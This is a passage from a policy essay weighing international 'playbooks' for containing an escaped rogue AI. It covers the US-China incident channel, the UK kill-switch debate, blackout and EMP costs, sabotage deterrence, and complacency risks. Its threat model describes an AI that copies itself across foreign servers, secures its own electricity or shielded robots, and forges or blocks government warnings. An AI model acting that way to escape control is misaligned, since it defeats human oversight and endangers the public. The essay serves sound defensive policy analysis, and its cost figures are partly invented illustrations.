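The nearest thing to an international commitment in 2026 is a proposal that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that he presented it as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen, out of the talks.

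Within a week both governments had announced an agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI), and the Chinese State Council promised one for "AI incidents". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Those communications could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI incident at first looks like an attack.

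Neither quoted statement defines "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Presidents Trump and Xi were to settle the details at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military operations on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi called for more communication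 on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. None of these accounts says who will answer the incident channel or what will count as an incident. The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The pledge on military AI is irrelevant to a containment playbook, since it obliges nobody to close anything. The channel could do more good than its modest terms suggest, because even a line that only carries warnings can raise q if the two sides have used it often enough to recognize a sincere one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want Washington and Beijing to acquire "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

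A binding promise to shut down data centers looks unlikely. VOA reports that Trump has declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He also told CBS News that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put America "in a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times. The same article cites Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI, who expects binding agreements on specific standards to be difficult in the short term, and more progress from exchanges between technical researchers who can compare their evaluations. Such exchanges might help a playbook more than another summit would, because those researchers' judgment would raise or lower q during an incident.

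### Britain declines a switch of its own

Governments can also prepare, without a treaty, to close data centers on their own territory. Britain considered this in September 2026 and decided against it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the state shut down a malfunctioning model. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar one with the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it would give a minister last-resort powers to order data centers in the UK to shut down during AI emergencies. In PoliticsHome, Sobel called the power necessary but "not without its limits".

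The UK government rejected the idea on 11 September. Its spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that officials were still considering more targeted measures. According to Arab48 (2026), the decision made the amendment less likely to pass but did not end its course through Parliament.

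In the model, this argument concerns D. The government didn't dispute the danger, and the Prime Minister had acknowledged "risks to national security" that same week. The government said that shutdowns in Britain would not decide the outcome. That is a fair point about an AI that is developed abroad and never runs in Britain, but a weak one about copies on British servers, which only someone with authority in Britain can reach. If every host state reasoned this way, none would have a shutdown switch, even though each would be right that its own switch was not enough.

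The decision also matters for any future treaty. Clement-Jones argues that the British government has no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. If he is right, Britain could sign a playbook in good faith and then be unable to carry it out, a simpler kind of failure that critics overlook when they worry only about host states breaking their promises.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts of AI development, accepted part of the government's reasoning. He thought it better to have kill switches than not, but urged British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to adopt rules that would meaningfully slow AI development. With a domestic switch alone, he said, "you're still going to be steamrolled" by superintelligences from the US (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). His comment concerns an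 AI already far more capable than people. For the weaker systems of 2026, a switch in the country where the copies run might well be enough, and Britain would still need one for any copies that reached it.

### What states did with the health regulations

Governments have already faced an emergency with a binding plan in place, the International Health Regulations. The regulations cover 196 states and require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of establishing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Other states may go beyond WHO's advice in their response only with a scientific justification, and they must explain any serious disruption of international traffic to WHO within 48 hours. The regulations contain no penalties.

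Covid-19 tested whether states would follow the International Health Regulations on sharing outbreak information and limiting travel restrictions. According to WHO's timeline, it asked China on 1 January 2020 for information about the cluster of cases in Wuhan and received it on 3 January, although the regulations allow 24 hours for a first reply. On 30 January, WHO declared an emergency and advised against restricting travel or trade. The next day, the United States announced a ban on most foreign travellers from China. By late February, 38 countries had reported measures to WHO that significantly interfered with international traffic, and within a few months nearly every country had restricted travel in some way.

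South African scientists found the Omicron variant in November 2021, and the country promptly reported it to WHO. Within days, dozens of countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. Governments and AI companies could learn from this that reporting a problem quickly leads to punishment. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", as Khaleej Times reports. Slow notice is not unique to China, since Australia's government waited 84 days in the Medicare case.

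So far this favours the critics, but the comparison with the health regulations is imperfect. The regulations mostly called for states to refrain from protecting themselves, and many refused. A playbook would call for drastic action, which governments took in early 2020 without a treaty requiring it. They closed schools, shops and factories at enormous expense because they believed that the threat was real and that the closures would protect their own people whatever neighbouring countries did.

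That second belief marks an important difference. Suppose that closing its data centers spares a country part of the loss, B, even if the plan fails elsewhere. The condition becomes roughly

q × (L × D + B) > C

In the ten-party example, the state would comply only if B were at least about 2,270, or 11% of L. That seems attainable if the AI does its harm through local machines, as a virus does through local infections. But if the AI can do the same damage from servers on another continent, B is close to zero and the host state again depends on everyone else.

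Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a committee to help states implement the regulations. Even after a pandemic that killed millions of people, governments chose not to give the committee power to punish anyone, and the United States rejected the amendments.

### What proponents reply

Proponents can answer that every state wants to survive. No government would like closing a data center in its own capital, but none gains by letting a rogue AI win. On this view, compliance is easier to secure than in disarmament, where a state that cheats gains an advantage.

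The model supports them once the evidence is good. If q rises to 50%, the gain from complying in the ten-party case is almost 3,900, thirteen times the cost. A government would then comply even if it thought each of the others only 70% likely to do so. RAND's players likewise turned to cooperation with China when they learned that an AI was responsible. But good evidence takes time, and the closures achieve most in the first hours, when there are few copies and q is low. Shared survival is a strong motive, but it may take hold only after those hours have passed. Anything that speeds up verification therefore also makes states more willing to comply, which is an additional reason to give it money and attention, and one that doesn't apply to treaty language.

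Another reply is that the agreement can have few parties, because few countries host much advanced computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, attributed about 75% of the computing power in their dataset to the United States and 15% to China. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI clusters and is now more than a year old, but there is little doubt that these two countries lead. If they are the only parties that matter, the two-party row of the model applies, in which both comply.

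The rest of the world has the other 10% of suitable chips. If the total is about 10 million, as in the earlier calculation, and each copy of a large model needs 13, those chips could run about 77,000 copies. An agreement among many states would cover more chips than one between two, but it would be harder to keep. The best compromise is probably to start with the United States and China and add other host states in order of capacity, each joining once the existing members have shown that they can close their data centers. Neither kind of agreement would do much against a model small enough to run on laptops.

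Finally, every government can close its own data centers without asking anyone. This is the most practical of the replies, because no foreign government controls the shutdown and a state can pass the necessary law, list its data centers and rehearse the procedure by itself. Public rehearsals would also raise other governments' estimate of its reliability, and in the ten-party example a rise from 90% to 93% is enough to change the outcome. Britain has chosen not to take the first step. China has gone some way towards this with its national emergency plan for AI incidents, and Xi called in the summer of 2026 for "early warning and emergency response systems".

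### Sabotage in place of promises

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offer an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that does not depend on states keeping their promises. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes a dangerous bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert interference, then move to cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb the data centers. Each state holds back because it knows the others can do this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already roughly describes relations between the great powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

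Sabotage deals with the commitment problem because a state that sabotages a rival is acting in its own interest at that moment. The threat of sabotage could also enforce a playbook. Suppose a host state that refuses to close its data centers would lose 600 if they were attacked. In the ten-party case, about a 12% chance of attack would be enough to make the state close them itself.

The main criticism is that states can't see what they are supposed to deter, which the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls an observability problem. A missile launch shows up on radar, but an AI project can become dangerous through a better algorithm that outsiders don't know about. Rivals might then strike an ordinary project or miss a dangerous one. A defender of deterrence can reply that nuclear deterrence also tolerated vague thresholds and poor intelligence, and that uncertainty may make everyone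 more careful. This reply is plausible for a giant training project, which takes months and uses a lot of electricity.

Sabotage is much less plausible against an AI that has already escaped. The saboteur would have to know where the copies are, which nobody knows, and destroying a few data centers would not remove an AI that also runs elsewhere. The sabotage would also come at a bad time. RAND's players considered a Chinese cyberattack on the United States an act of war, and some heavier measures could look like the start of a nuclear war. Even a well-intentioned government that sabotaged a rival's data centers during an AI emergency would add another unexplained attack to those the rival's officials were already trying to attribute.

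## Whether carrying out the plan would do more harm than the AI

A containment plan could leave people worse off than if nobody had acted, even if the alarm were genuine, every state complied, and networks and power stations shut down on schedule. Hospitals, water pumps and banks need the same electricity and cables as the AI.

### When a measure is worth its cost

A measure is worth taking only if the expected loss it averts exceeds the loss it causes:

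r × L > C

L is the loss if the AI succeeds, r is how much the measure lowers the chance of that loss, and C is the damage the measure does.

Gruetzemacher's rule comes close to this, allowing a class of measures once the incident is about as damaging as the measures, but it leaves out r. Under his rule, a government could accept a power cut that does 300 units of damage to fight an AI that would do 1,000, even if the AI had its own generators and the cut didn't affect it.

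The harm the heavier measures would do is hard to estimate, because no government has ever cut off a country's power to stop an AI. But Spain and Portugal lost power for most of a day in 2025, and researchers have since measured the harm.

### Ten hours without power

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal shut down completely. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in more than 20 years and attributes it to fast voltage increases that made generators disconnect one after another. Most places had power again after about ten hours. Some waited up to 16, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, and even that was considered a remarkably quick recovery.

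Estimates of what the blackout cost Spain vary by a factor of four. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used card payments and cash withdrawals to estimate that household spending fell by 34% that day. Households made up over half of the shortfall in the next two days, leaving a net loss of less than €400 million. The government also counted lost industrial production and put the preliminary upper limit at €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). The main business lobby estimated €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual output. Deccan Herald's *Post-blackout in Spain and Portugal, companies count the cost* (2025) reports that the lobby expected oil refineries to need a week or more to resume full operation.

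Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout, but the true number was probably higher. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared deaths with the number expected from 2010 to 2024 data. They found 167 additional deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two (95% interval 28 to 300), and no clear increase in Portugal. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 for Spain, but their interval included zero. In the later study, the increase is no longer visible over the full week, possibly because the blackout killed very frail people who would otherwise have died a few days later. The weather was mild, and an outage during a heatwave or a cold spell would probably have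 killed more.

These figures support the case for a playbook. Suppose the AI threatens a loss of €20,000 billion, as in the earlier example about host states. At the highest cost estimate, a ten-hour blackout is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by just 0.008 percentage points. Adding €10 million for each of the 167 deaths raises this threshold to only about 0.016 percentage points.

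### From one day to a month

A blackout meant to contain an AI would have to last until someone removed the AI, which could take weeks. Gruetzemacher expects that even days without digital infrastructure could cause severe supply shortages, and he considers power the most dangerous thing to switch off.

The harm from a power shutdown probably grows faster than its length, because reserves run out one after another. A portable oxygen device lasts two to eight hours on its battery. Phone masts stop working when their batteries run out, and hospitals lose power when their generators run out of fuel. Refrigerated food and medicines spoil within days. Restarting the grid also gets harder if many countries switch off together. In 2025, electricity from France and Morocco helped Spain restart its grid, but in a global shutdown no neighbour would have power to send.

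The table puts the cost of the blackout's first day at €1.6 billion and compares two invented assumptions about how the cost grows after that. The last column shows how much the blackout must reduce the chance of a €20 trillion loss to be worthwhile if its cost grows with the square of its duration.

| Duration | Cost if proportional to time (€ billion) | Cost if it grows with the square (€ billion) | Reduction in risk needed (percentage points) |
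|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.008 |
| 7 days | 11 | 78 | 0.4 |
| 30 days | 48 | 1,440 | 7.2 |
| 90 days | 144 | 12,960 | 65 |

If harm grew only in proportion to time, even 90 days would require a reduction of less than one percentage point. The objection to power cuts therefore depends mostly on how harm grows after the first few days, and nobody has good numbers for that. Smith and colleagues report that the players in RAND's crisis exercise expected their emergency measures to have large side effects on society but didn't know how large, and asked for estimates.

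### One data center or a whole country

Even a measure that is better than doing nothing may be a bad choice if a milder one would work almost as well. Suppose an AI runs in a single data center and has a 20% chance of causing the €20,000 billion loss. The government can close the site, which costs €1 billion (an invented figure), or cut the whole country's power for a month, which costs €1,440 billion (from the table).

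| Measure | Remaining chance of the loss | Expected loss averted (€ billion) | Cost (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the data center | 2% | 3,600 | 1 |
| Cut the country's power | 1% | 3,800 | 1,440 |

Closing the data center and cutting the country's power would each be better than doing nothing. But closing the data center would provide most of the benefit, and cutting the power instead would avert only another €200 billion in harm at an extra cost of €1,439 billion. So the government should close the data center and leave the power on.

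The answer changes if the AI has spread to household devices. Closing the site might then leave a 19% chance of the loss, and cutting the power an 8% chance. The power cut would therefore avert an extra €2,200 billion in expected losses, which is more than it would cost. However, an AI that fits on household devices is probably one of Gruetzemacher's swarms of modest agents, which may not be able to do €20,000 billion of damage. If the loss (L) is only €2,000 billion, the power cut averts an extra €220 billion, far less than it would cost.

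Cutting a country's power therefore makes sense mainly against an AI that is both widespread and extremely dangerous. Gruetzemacher's worst type fits this description, but it is also the most likely to have secured its own electricity.

Closing data centers will sometimes do harm too. During the Spanish blackout, online spending also fell in parts of Spain that still had power, probably because servers on the mainland were down, according to CaixaBank Research. Papernot, the security researcher quoted by NDTV, expects computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch as more institutions rely on AI, because their legitimate work would stop too. He calls the costs "enormous". Closing a data center without warning could already do harm if it runs the systems of several hospitals. Governments would need a list of such sites in advance, and RAND's players had none for critical infrastructure.

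### Disabling the people who fight the AI

A shutdown can also lower r, because the people looking for the AI also need power and networks to find infected machines, share what they learn and agree on what to do next. Meanwhile, someone has to keep the population alive.

A blackout in Spain gives an idea of how quickly losing power can disrupt emergency care. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout in Spain*, found that none of the country's ambulance services had a plan for a blackout. Mobile networks became overloaded or failed, and some emergency calls didn't connect. Some services had older radios that still worked, but staff often didn't know how to use them. Managers had trouble reaching off-duty colleagues, and most petrol stations couldn't pump fuel. At least one person died when a home ventilator stopped. These problems arose within hours, even though police, firefighters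 and utility companies worked together well.

Some of the best tools for responding to a rogue AI are themselves AI systems. Hugging Face's investigators depended on one, and in all of RAND's exercises at least some players wanted AI for defence. If governments closed every large data center, they would also lose these tools or have to run them on whatever machines they had kept.

A shutdown helps only if it slows the AI more than it slows the people trying to stop it. Suppose an AI needs 100 hours of undisturbed work to become unstoppable, and responders need 150 hours to find and remove it.

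| Situation | AI's speed | Responders' speed | AI is unstoppable after | Responders finish after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown | 100% | 100% | 100 hours | 150 hours |
| Shutdown, responders have backups | 20% | 50% | 500 hours | 300 hours |
| Shutdown, responders have no backups | 20% | 10% | 500 hours | 1,500 hours |

A shutdown lets responders win when they would otherwise lose, provided they can keep working at half speed. If they have no backups, they lose by a wider margin than they would have without the shutdown, even though it makes the AI five times slower.

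How a shutdown affects the search for the AI depends on whether governments cut networks or power. If they disconnect networks but leave the power on, technicians can still search data centers in person and report by satellite phone or radio. A general power cut stops an AI that has no electricity of its own, but it also stops the search, and the AI may start again when the power returns.

People might also destroy useful equipment on their own initiative. Some of RAND's players wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that could be dangerous, such as robots. Others objected that this could wreck systems the country needed to end the crisis, and the players never agreed.

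### Nuclear explosions in space

The most extreme measure in Vermeer's study is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground.

The part of the pulse that matters most for computers is a very fast, intense burst called E1. It creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. That can be enough to destroy small components connected to the antenna. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment attached to long cables is especially vulnerable. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly strengthens the field.

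A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which cuts the pulse's field to a tenth, so the same antenna would receive 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and masonry provide less shielding, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have protection against static electricity, which helps against E1 too. Vermeer thinks the construction of large data centers may shield them particularly well. He sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

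The strong part of the pulse also covers a fairly small area. The warhead has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the strongest field on the ground. A single explosion can then affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the maximum. Only about 100,000 square kilometres get more than three quarters of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take

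15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150

explosions. They couldn't all happen at once, because each one ionizes the atmosphere, which then needs some time to recover before the next pulse can work properly. Nobody knows how long.

A later, slower part of the pulse, called E3, can badly damage power lines and the equipment connected to them. That damage might stop an AI whose computers survived E1, but it would leave people without electricity for much longer than the blackout in Spain did, because Spain's grid was mostly intact and only had to be restarted.

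The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon seems likely to hurt people more than the AI, because it does the most damage to the power grid and anything on long cables, and the least to computers in a metal building with its own generators. Vermeer warns that an AI with shielded robots or good backups could recover while people had lost the computers, phones and power they needed to fight it. The pulse would make more sense if the AI depended on the public grid and had no reserves, but then people could switch off the grid instead of using nuclear weapons.

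### Why it would look like a first strike

Other nuclear powers would see missiles leaving an American base or submarine and could not check whether the warheads would explode in space or over their cities. Vermeer says the operation would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" and could provoke retaliation, possibly even from friendly countries.

The plan would still look like a nuclear attack after the first warhead exploded, because an attacker who wanted to win a nuclear war might well start by using an electromagnetic pulse to disable the enemy's communications. The necessary pauses between explosions would increase the danger. Governments that had just lost contact with some of their forces would know that more warheads were coming, and might decide to launch their own missiles while they still could.

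A country that used the pulse only above its own territory would still hit its neighbours. One explosion over the middle of Germany would affect an area almost three times the country's size.

Suppose a nuclear war would be as bad as the catastrophe the AI threatens. If the pulse has a 10% chance of provoking nuclear retaliation, it has to lower the AI's chance of success by more than 10 percentage points to do more good than harm, even before counting the damage from the pulse itself. The pulse's effect on shielded data centers is so uncertain that it is hard to see how a government could be confident of that. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option.

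### Warning other governments and escalating in steps

Proponents could reply that governments can warn each other. Vermeer himself ties the danger of retaliation to a lack of multilateral communication and credible signals of intent, and a playbook could provide both.

Warning other countries would help, but a government planning a real first strike would send the same warning. The recipient would have to believe it within minutes, while missiles were in the air. Players in one of RAND's exercises pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Such an AI might forge a warning or block a real one. Even if everyone believed the warning, other countries would lose their power grids, and few would agree to that in advance.

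Advance notice seems much more useful for measures that don't involve nuclear weapons. Armed forces use the internet too, so a sudden loss of connections could look like preparation for an attack. If a government tells its rivals which networks it is about to disconnect, and leaves military hotlines working, they have less reason to panic. They can also wait to see whether it does what it announced, which is hardly possible with missiles.

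A more general reply is that nobody proposes to start with the most harmful measures. Gruetzemacher would escalate in steps. Similarly, all four groups of RAND's players wanted ways to shut down only the riskiest robots, vehicles and infrastructure controls, and doubted that the United States could shut such systems down on a wide scale.

Graduated measures are better than a general shutdown at the first alarm. They prevent the mistake in the data-center example, where a government cuts the power when closing one site would be enough. But each step takes time. If copies of the AI double every 6 hours and the government waits 12 hours to see whether each measure has worked, the number of copies quadruples before the next step. After three failed steps, there are 64 times as many copies.

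Governments could avoid much of this delay by taking all the cheap measures at once. If closing ten suspicious sites costs €10 billion, they would gain little by closing them one at a time to see whether nine would have been enough. Caution is useful mainly before the expensive measures, where a mistake costs hundreds of billions.

### Whether the last resort comes too late

Gruetzemacher would reserve widespread shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure for when humanity is about to lose control of its future. If human survival is at stake, nearly any harm seems acceptable, so the objection that the shutdowns do too much harm would be much weaker.

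However, by the time officials are sure the danger is that great, the AI may have become very hard to stop. Even after a genuine alarm, they may not know at first how much damage it could do. In the following invented example, they become more certain every day, while a month-long power cut becomes less effective. The power cut still costs €1,440 billion, and the possible loss from the AI is €20,000 billion.

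| Time since escape | Credence that the AI could cause the full loss | Reduction in risk if it could | Expected loss averted (€ billion) | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 5% | 60 points | 600 | No |
| 2 days | 20% | 40 points | 1,600 | Yes |
| 4 days | 60% | 10 points | 1,200 | No |
| 7 days | 95% | 3 points | 570 | No |

The power cut is worthwhile only around the second day, when officials still think the AI probably can't do that much damage. A government that insists on 95% confidence acts on day seven, too late to do much good. Gruetzemacher's framework is open to this problem because he demands near-certainty before such measures.

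Valuing human survival more highly doesn't solve the problem. If officials count the loss as 100 times larger, the power cut passes the test in every row, even the first. At 12 hours, acting immediately would avert an expected loss of €60,000 billion, while waiting until day seven and acting only if the danger had proved real would avert about €3,000 billion. The argument that justifies the most harmful measures therefore also supports using them early, on weak evidence. But officials who act at a credence of 5% will be wrong 19 times out of 20, each time putting a country through a month without power to stop an AI that was much less dangerous than they feared.

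Milder measures partly solve this problem. While a newly escaped AI still depends on computers that people can identify, closing the data centers that house them may work nearly as well as cutting the power, and it does little enough harm to be justified on weak evidence. Governments should therefore be quick to close data centers but very reluctant to cut power. If they wait too long, a power cut may be the only measure left, but by then it will probably be less effective against the AI and more harmful to people.

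Shutting down infrastructure as a last resort would happen in time more often if it didn't need an order. Gruetzemacher suggests that infrastructure may need protocols for shutting down by default when nobody can reach the people who control it. That would help if an AI had cut off the government, but engineers at a power station can't easily tell such an attack from an ordinary breakdown. During the Spanish blackout, communications failed across much of the country, and the grid operator didn't rule out a cyberattack until the next day. Under such a protocol, power stations might have stayed off that evening when they should have been restarting.

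## Whether having a plan weakens prevention

Critics think a containment plan could do harm even if nobody ever used it. It could give officials and companies false assurance, leading them to take less care over prevention. They also argue that work on the plan uses up money, specialists and political attention that governments could have spent on stopping a rogue AI from arising. Either harm can occur without the other, since officials could be falsely assured by a plan that cost nothing to write, or put resources into one that everyone knew was poor.

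### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke looked at how governments and companies prepare for nuclear attacks, reactor meltdowns and giant oil spills. He called many of their plans "fantasy documents", meaning plans that reassure people but wouldn't work. The US Postal Service, for example, had a plan for nuclear war that set out who would replace whom if someone died. Guillén (2001) recounts in a review of the book that members of Congress asked which survivors would be able to write letters or pay bills, let alone read them.

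Clarke got the idea in Alaska. Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the supertanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound and lost nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, which ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies, was responsible for responding first. It had a 248-page plan with a scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons. Clarke, in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989), describes both the scenario and the actual response:

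| | Alyeska's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Waves under 2 feet, winds of 5 knots | Calm at first, then winds of 70 miles per hour by the third day |
| Floating barriers around the ship | Within 5 hours | After at least 35 hours |
| Chemicals to disperse the oil | No amount or time estimated | 4,000 gallons available, nearly 500,000 needed |
| Cooperation between agencies | Flawless | Nobody willing to make important decisions |
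| Result | 5% of the oil left in the environment | Almost 1,100 miles of oiled shoreline after two weeks |

Only one barge could carry the barriers to the ship. Alyeska was about to replace that barge and had unloaded the barriers, and reloading them took ten hours. Some of the aircraft for spraying the chemicals were as far away as Arizona.

Alyeska had not wanted to include the large spill in its plan. When state regulators insisted, the company included it but added that it thought such a spill "highly unlikely", and the regulators approved the plan. Clarke therefore doubts that greed alone explains what went wrong. Guillén also reads the book as showing that fantasy documents arise from conflicts among companies, regulators, courts and protest groups, and that none of them orchestrates the result.

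In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (University of Chicago Press, 2010), Clarke explains that the planners arrived at such figures by taking assumptions from small spills in fairly enclosed waters, where a cleanup can succeed, and applying them almost unchanged to a large spill.

Governments could easily make the same mistake with a playbook. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its agents within an hour of the alert, but they were running on its own machines. A government that allows one hour for stopping an AI in three countries is relying on evidence from an easier case. The equivalent of Alyeska's calm sea would be assuming that everyone believes the alarm, host states agree at once, and networks still carry their calls.

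Fantasy documents can also encourage people to take new risks. Clarke and Perrow, who studied the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, argue that organisations use plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others. An AI developer could likewise cite a playbook as a reason to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

### What people hear in "kill switch"

Few voters will read a playbook, but many may hear that their government has an AI kill switch. The phrase suggests a single device that can stop the AI immediately, and Axios pointed out that no such device exists.

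The phrase is accurate when a developer ends a test on its own machines. But in 2026 politicians and journalists also used it for the shutdown powers proposed in the United States and Britain. Neither country's powers could reach a copy on a foreign server whose owner doesn't know it is there. People who have seen a developer shut down a test may expect the government powers to work too, which is the same mistake Alyeska made.

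It isn't clear how many people the phrase "kill switch" misleads. The British government apparently wasn't misled when it rejected such a power, and Hinton's doubts about kill switches got wide coverage, so using the phrase also draws attention to its weakness. Still, legislators would lose nothing by naming a power after what it does, for instance "emergency data-center closure order", and this would avoid the confusion.

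### How much complacency a plan can afford

How harmful complacency is depends on how good the plan is. Suppose that a disaster has a probability of p without a plan and would cause a loss of L. The plan would prevent a fraction e of that loss, but it also makes people less careful, so the probability of the disaster rises to p′. The plan does net harm if

p′ × (1 − e) × L > p × L

or, after dividing by L and rearranging,

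p′ > p / (1 − e)

The size of the loss drops out, so this break-even point is the same for an expensive incident and for human extinction. If the disaster would have had a probability of 4% without the plan, the figures are:

| Fraction of the loss the plan prevents (e) | Probability above which it does net harm | Increase that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.08% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 4.44% | 11% |
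| 0.2 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 100% |

A plan that prevents a fifth of the loss is still worth having if people become somewhat careless, but one that prevents only a fiftieth does net harm after a barely noticeable slip in prevention. The heaviest measures, such as a nuclear pulse, could cause more loss than they prevent, in which case the plan would do harm even if nobody became complacent.

A plan may also look much more effective than it is, because most of the incidents in which people see it used may involve weak AIs. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance of an incident with a weak AI, which would cause a loss of 1, and a 1% chance of one with a highly capable AI, which would cause a loss of 100. The plan prevents half the loss from the weak AI but only 2% of the loss from the capable one. It lowers the expected loss from 1.1 to 1.03, so overall e is about 0.06, and a 7% rise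 in both probabilities would cancel the benefit. But ten out of eleven incidents would involve the weak AI, and anyone who judged the plan by those would put e at 0.5.

Suppose a government makes this mistake and relaxes prevention until the danger seems as great as it did before the plan. Because it believes the plan halves the loss, it lets the probabilities double. The expected loss is then 87% higher than without any plan.

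A government that judged the plan correctly and bore the whole loss itself might spend less on prevention, but it would have no reason to cut so far that it ended up worse off overall. A plan can therefore do harm by weakening prevention only if somebody overrates it, or if those who cut prevention don't bear the whole loss. Economists call the second problem moral hazard. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shop owner who is well insured against theft and so takes less care in locking up.

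A plan could also make people more careful. If a government explains that it may have to cut off the power for a month, voters might demand stricter rules for AI developers. If that lowered the probability of a disaster by 5%, even a plan with an e of 0.02 would reduce the expected loss by about 7%. A weak plan therefore helps or harms mainly through its effect on prevention.

### Whether plans make people careless

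Alaska looks like a clear case of false assurance. Alyeska had a team dedicated to preparing for and responding to oil spills, but in the early 1980s the company gave the team other main duties. The Coast Guard cut prevention by reducing its ability to monitor ships near Valdez. When a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard about the accident, he called it impossible because "we have the perfect system". The head of the state's environmental agency conceded that regulators had "placed too much trust in industry".

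But people may have become careless for another reason. Clarke himself suspects that 12 years without a catastrophic spill had made them feel safe, which could have happened without any plan. Guillén criticises the later book for wavering. In some places, Clarke seems to think that fantasy documents hardly affect what organisations do, but towards the end he says they reduce vigilance and prevention can suffer. Guillén suspects the second view is right but wanted better support for it.

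Studies of insurance and safety equipment show that protection makes people careless in some situations but not others. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* cites an estimate that traffic deaths rise by 2% for each percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers. It also reports that there is no evidence that seat-belt laws lead to riskier driving. A plausible explanation is that insurance covers some of the cost of causing an accident, while a driver wearing a seat belt still has every reason not to crash.

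A playbook works more like a seat belt for a government, since the country would suffer badly from a rogue AI even with a plan, but it could work like insurance for a developer, especially if the state pays for containment and other people bear most of the damage.

The closest parallel that researchers have studied in experiments is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space but leave the greenhouse gases in the air. Critics have long feared that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions, much as critics of the playbook fear that having a plan will weaken efforts to prevent rogue AI.

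Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested this on 2,284 Americans. They advertised a survey on current topics to hide its focus on the climate, and gave every participant three short texts. One group's texts included an explanation of climate change and solar geoengineering, with its benefits and risks. One comparison group read the same introduction to climate change, followed by ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and another read nothing about the climate. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a charity. They could also click on links to real petitions, and they answered questions about their views and intentions.

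| | Read about geoengineering | Read about cutting emissions | Read nothing about climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
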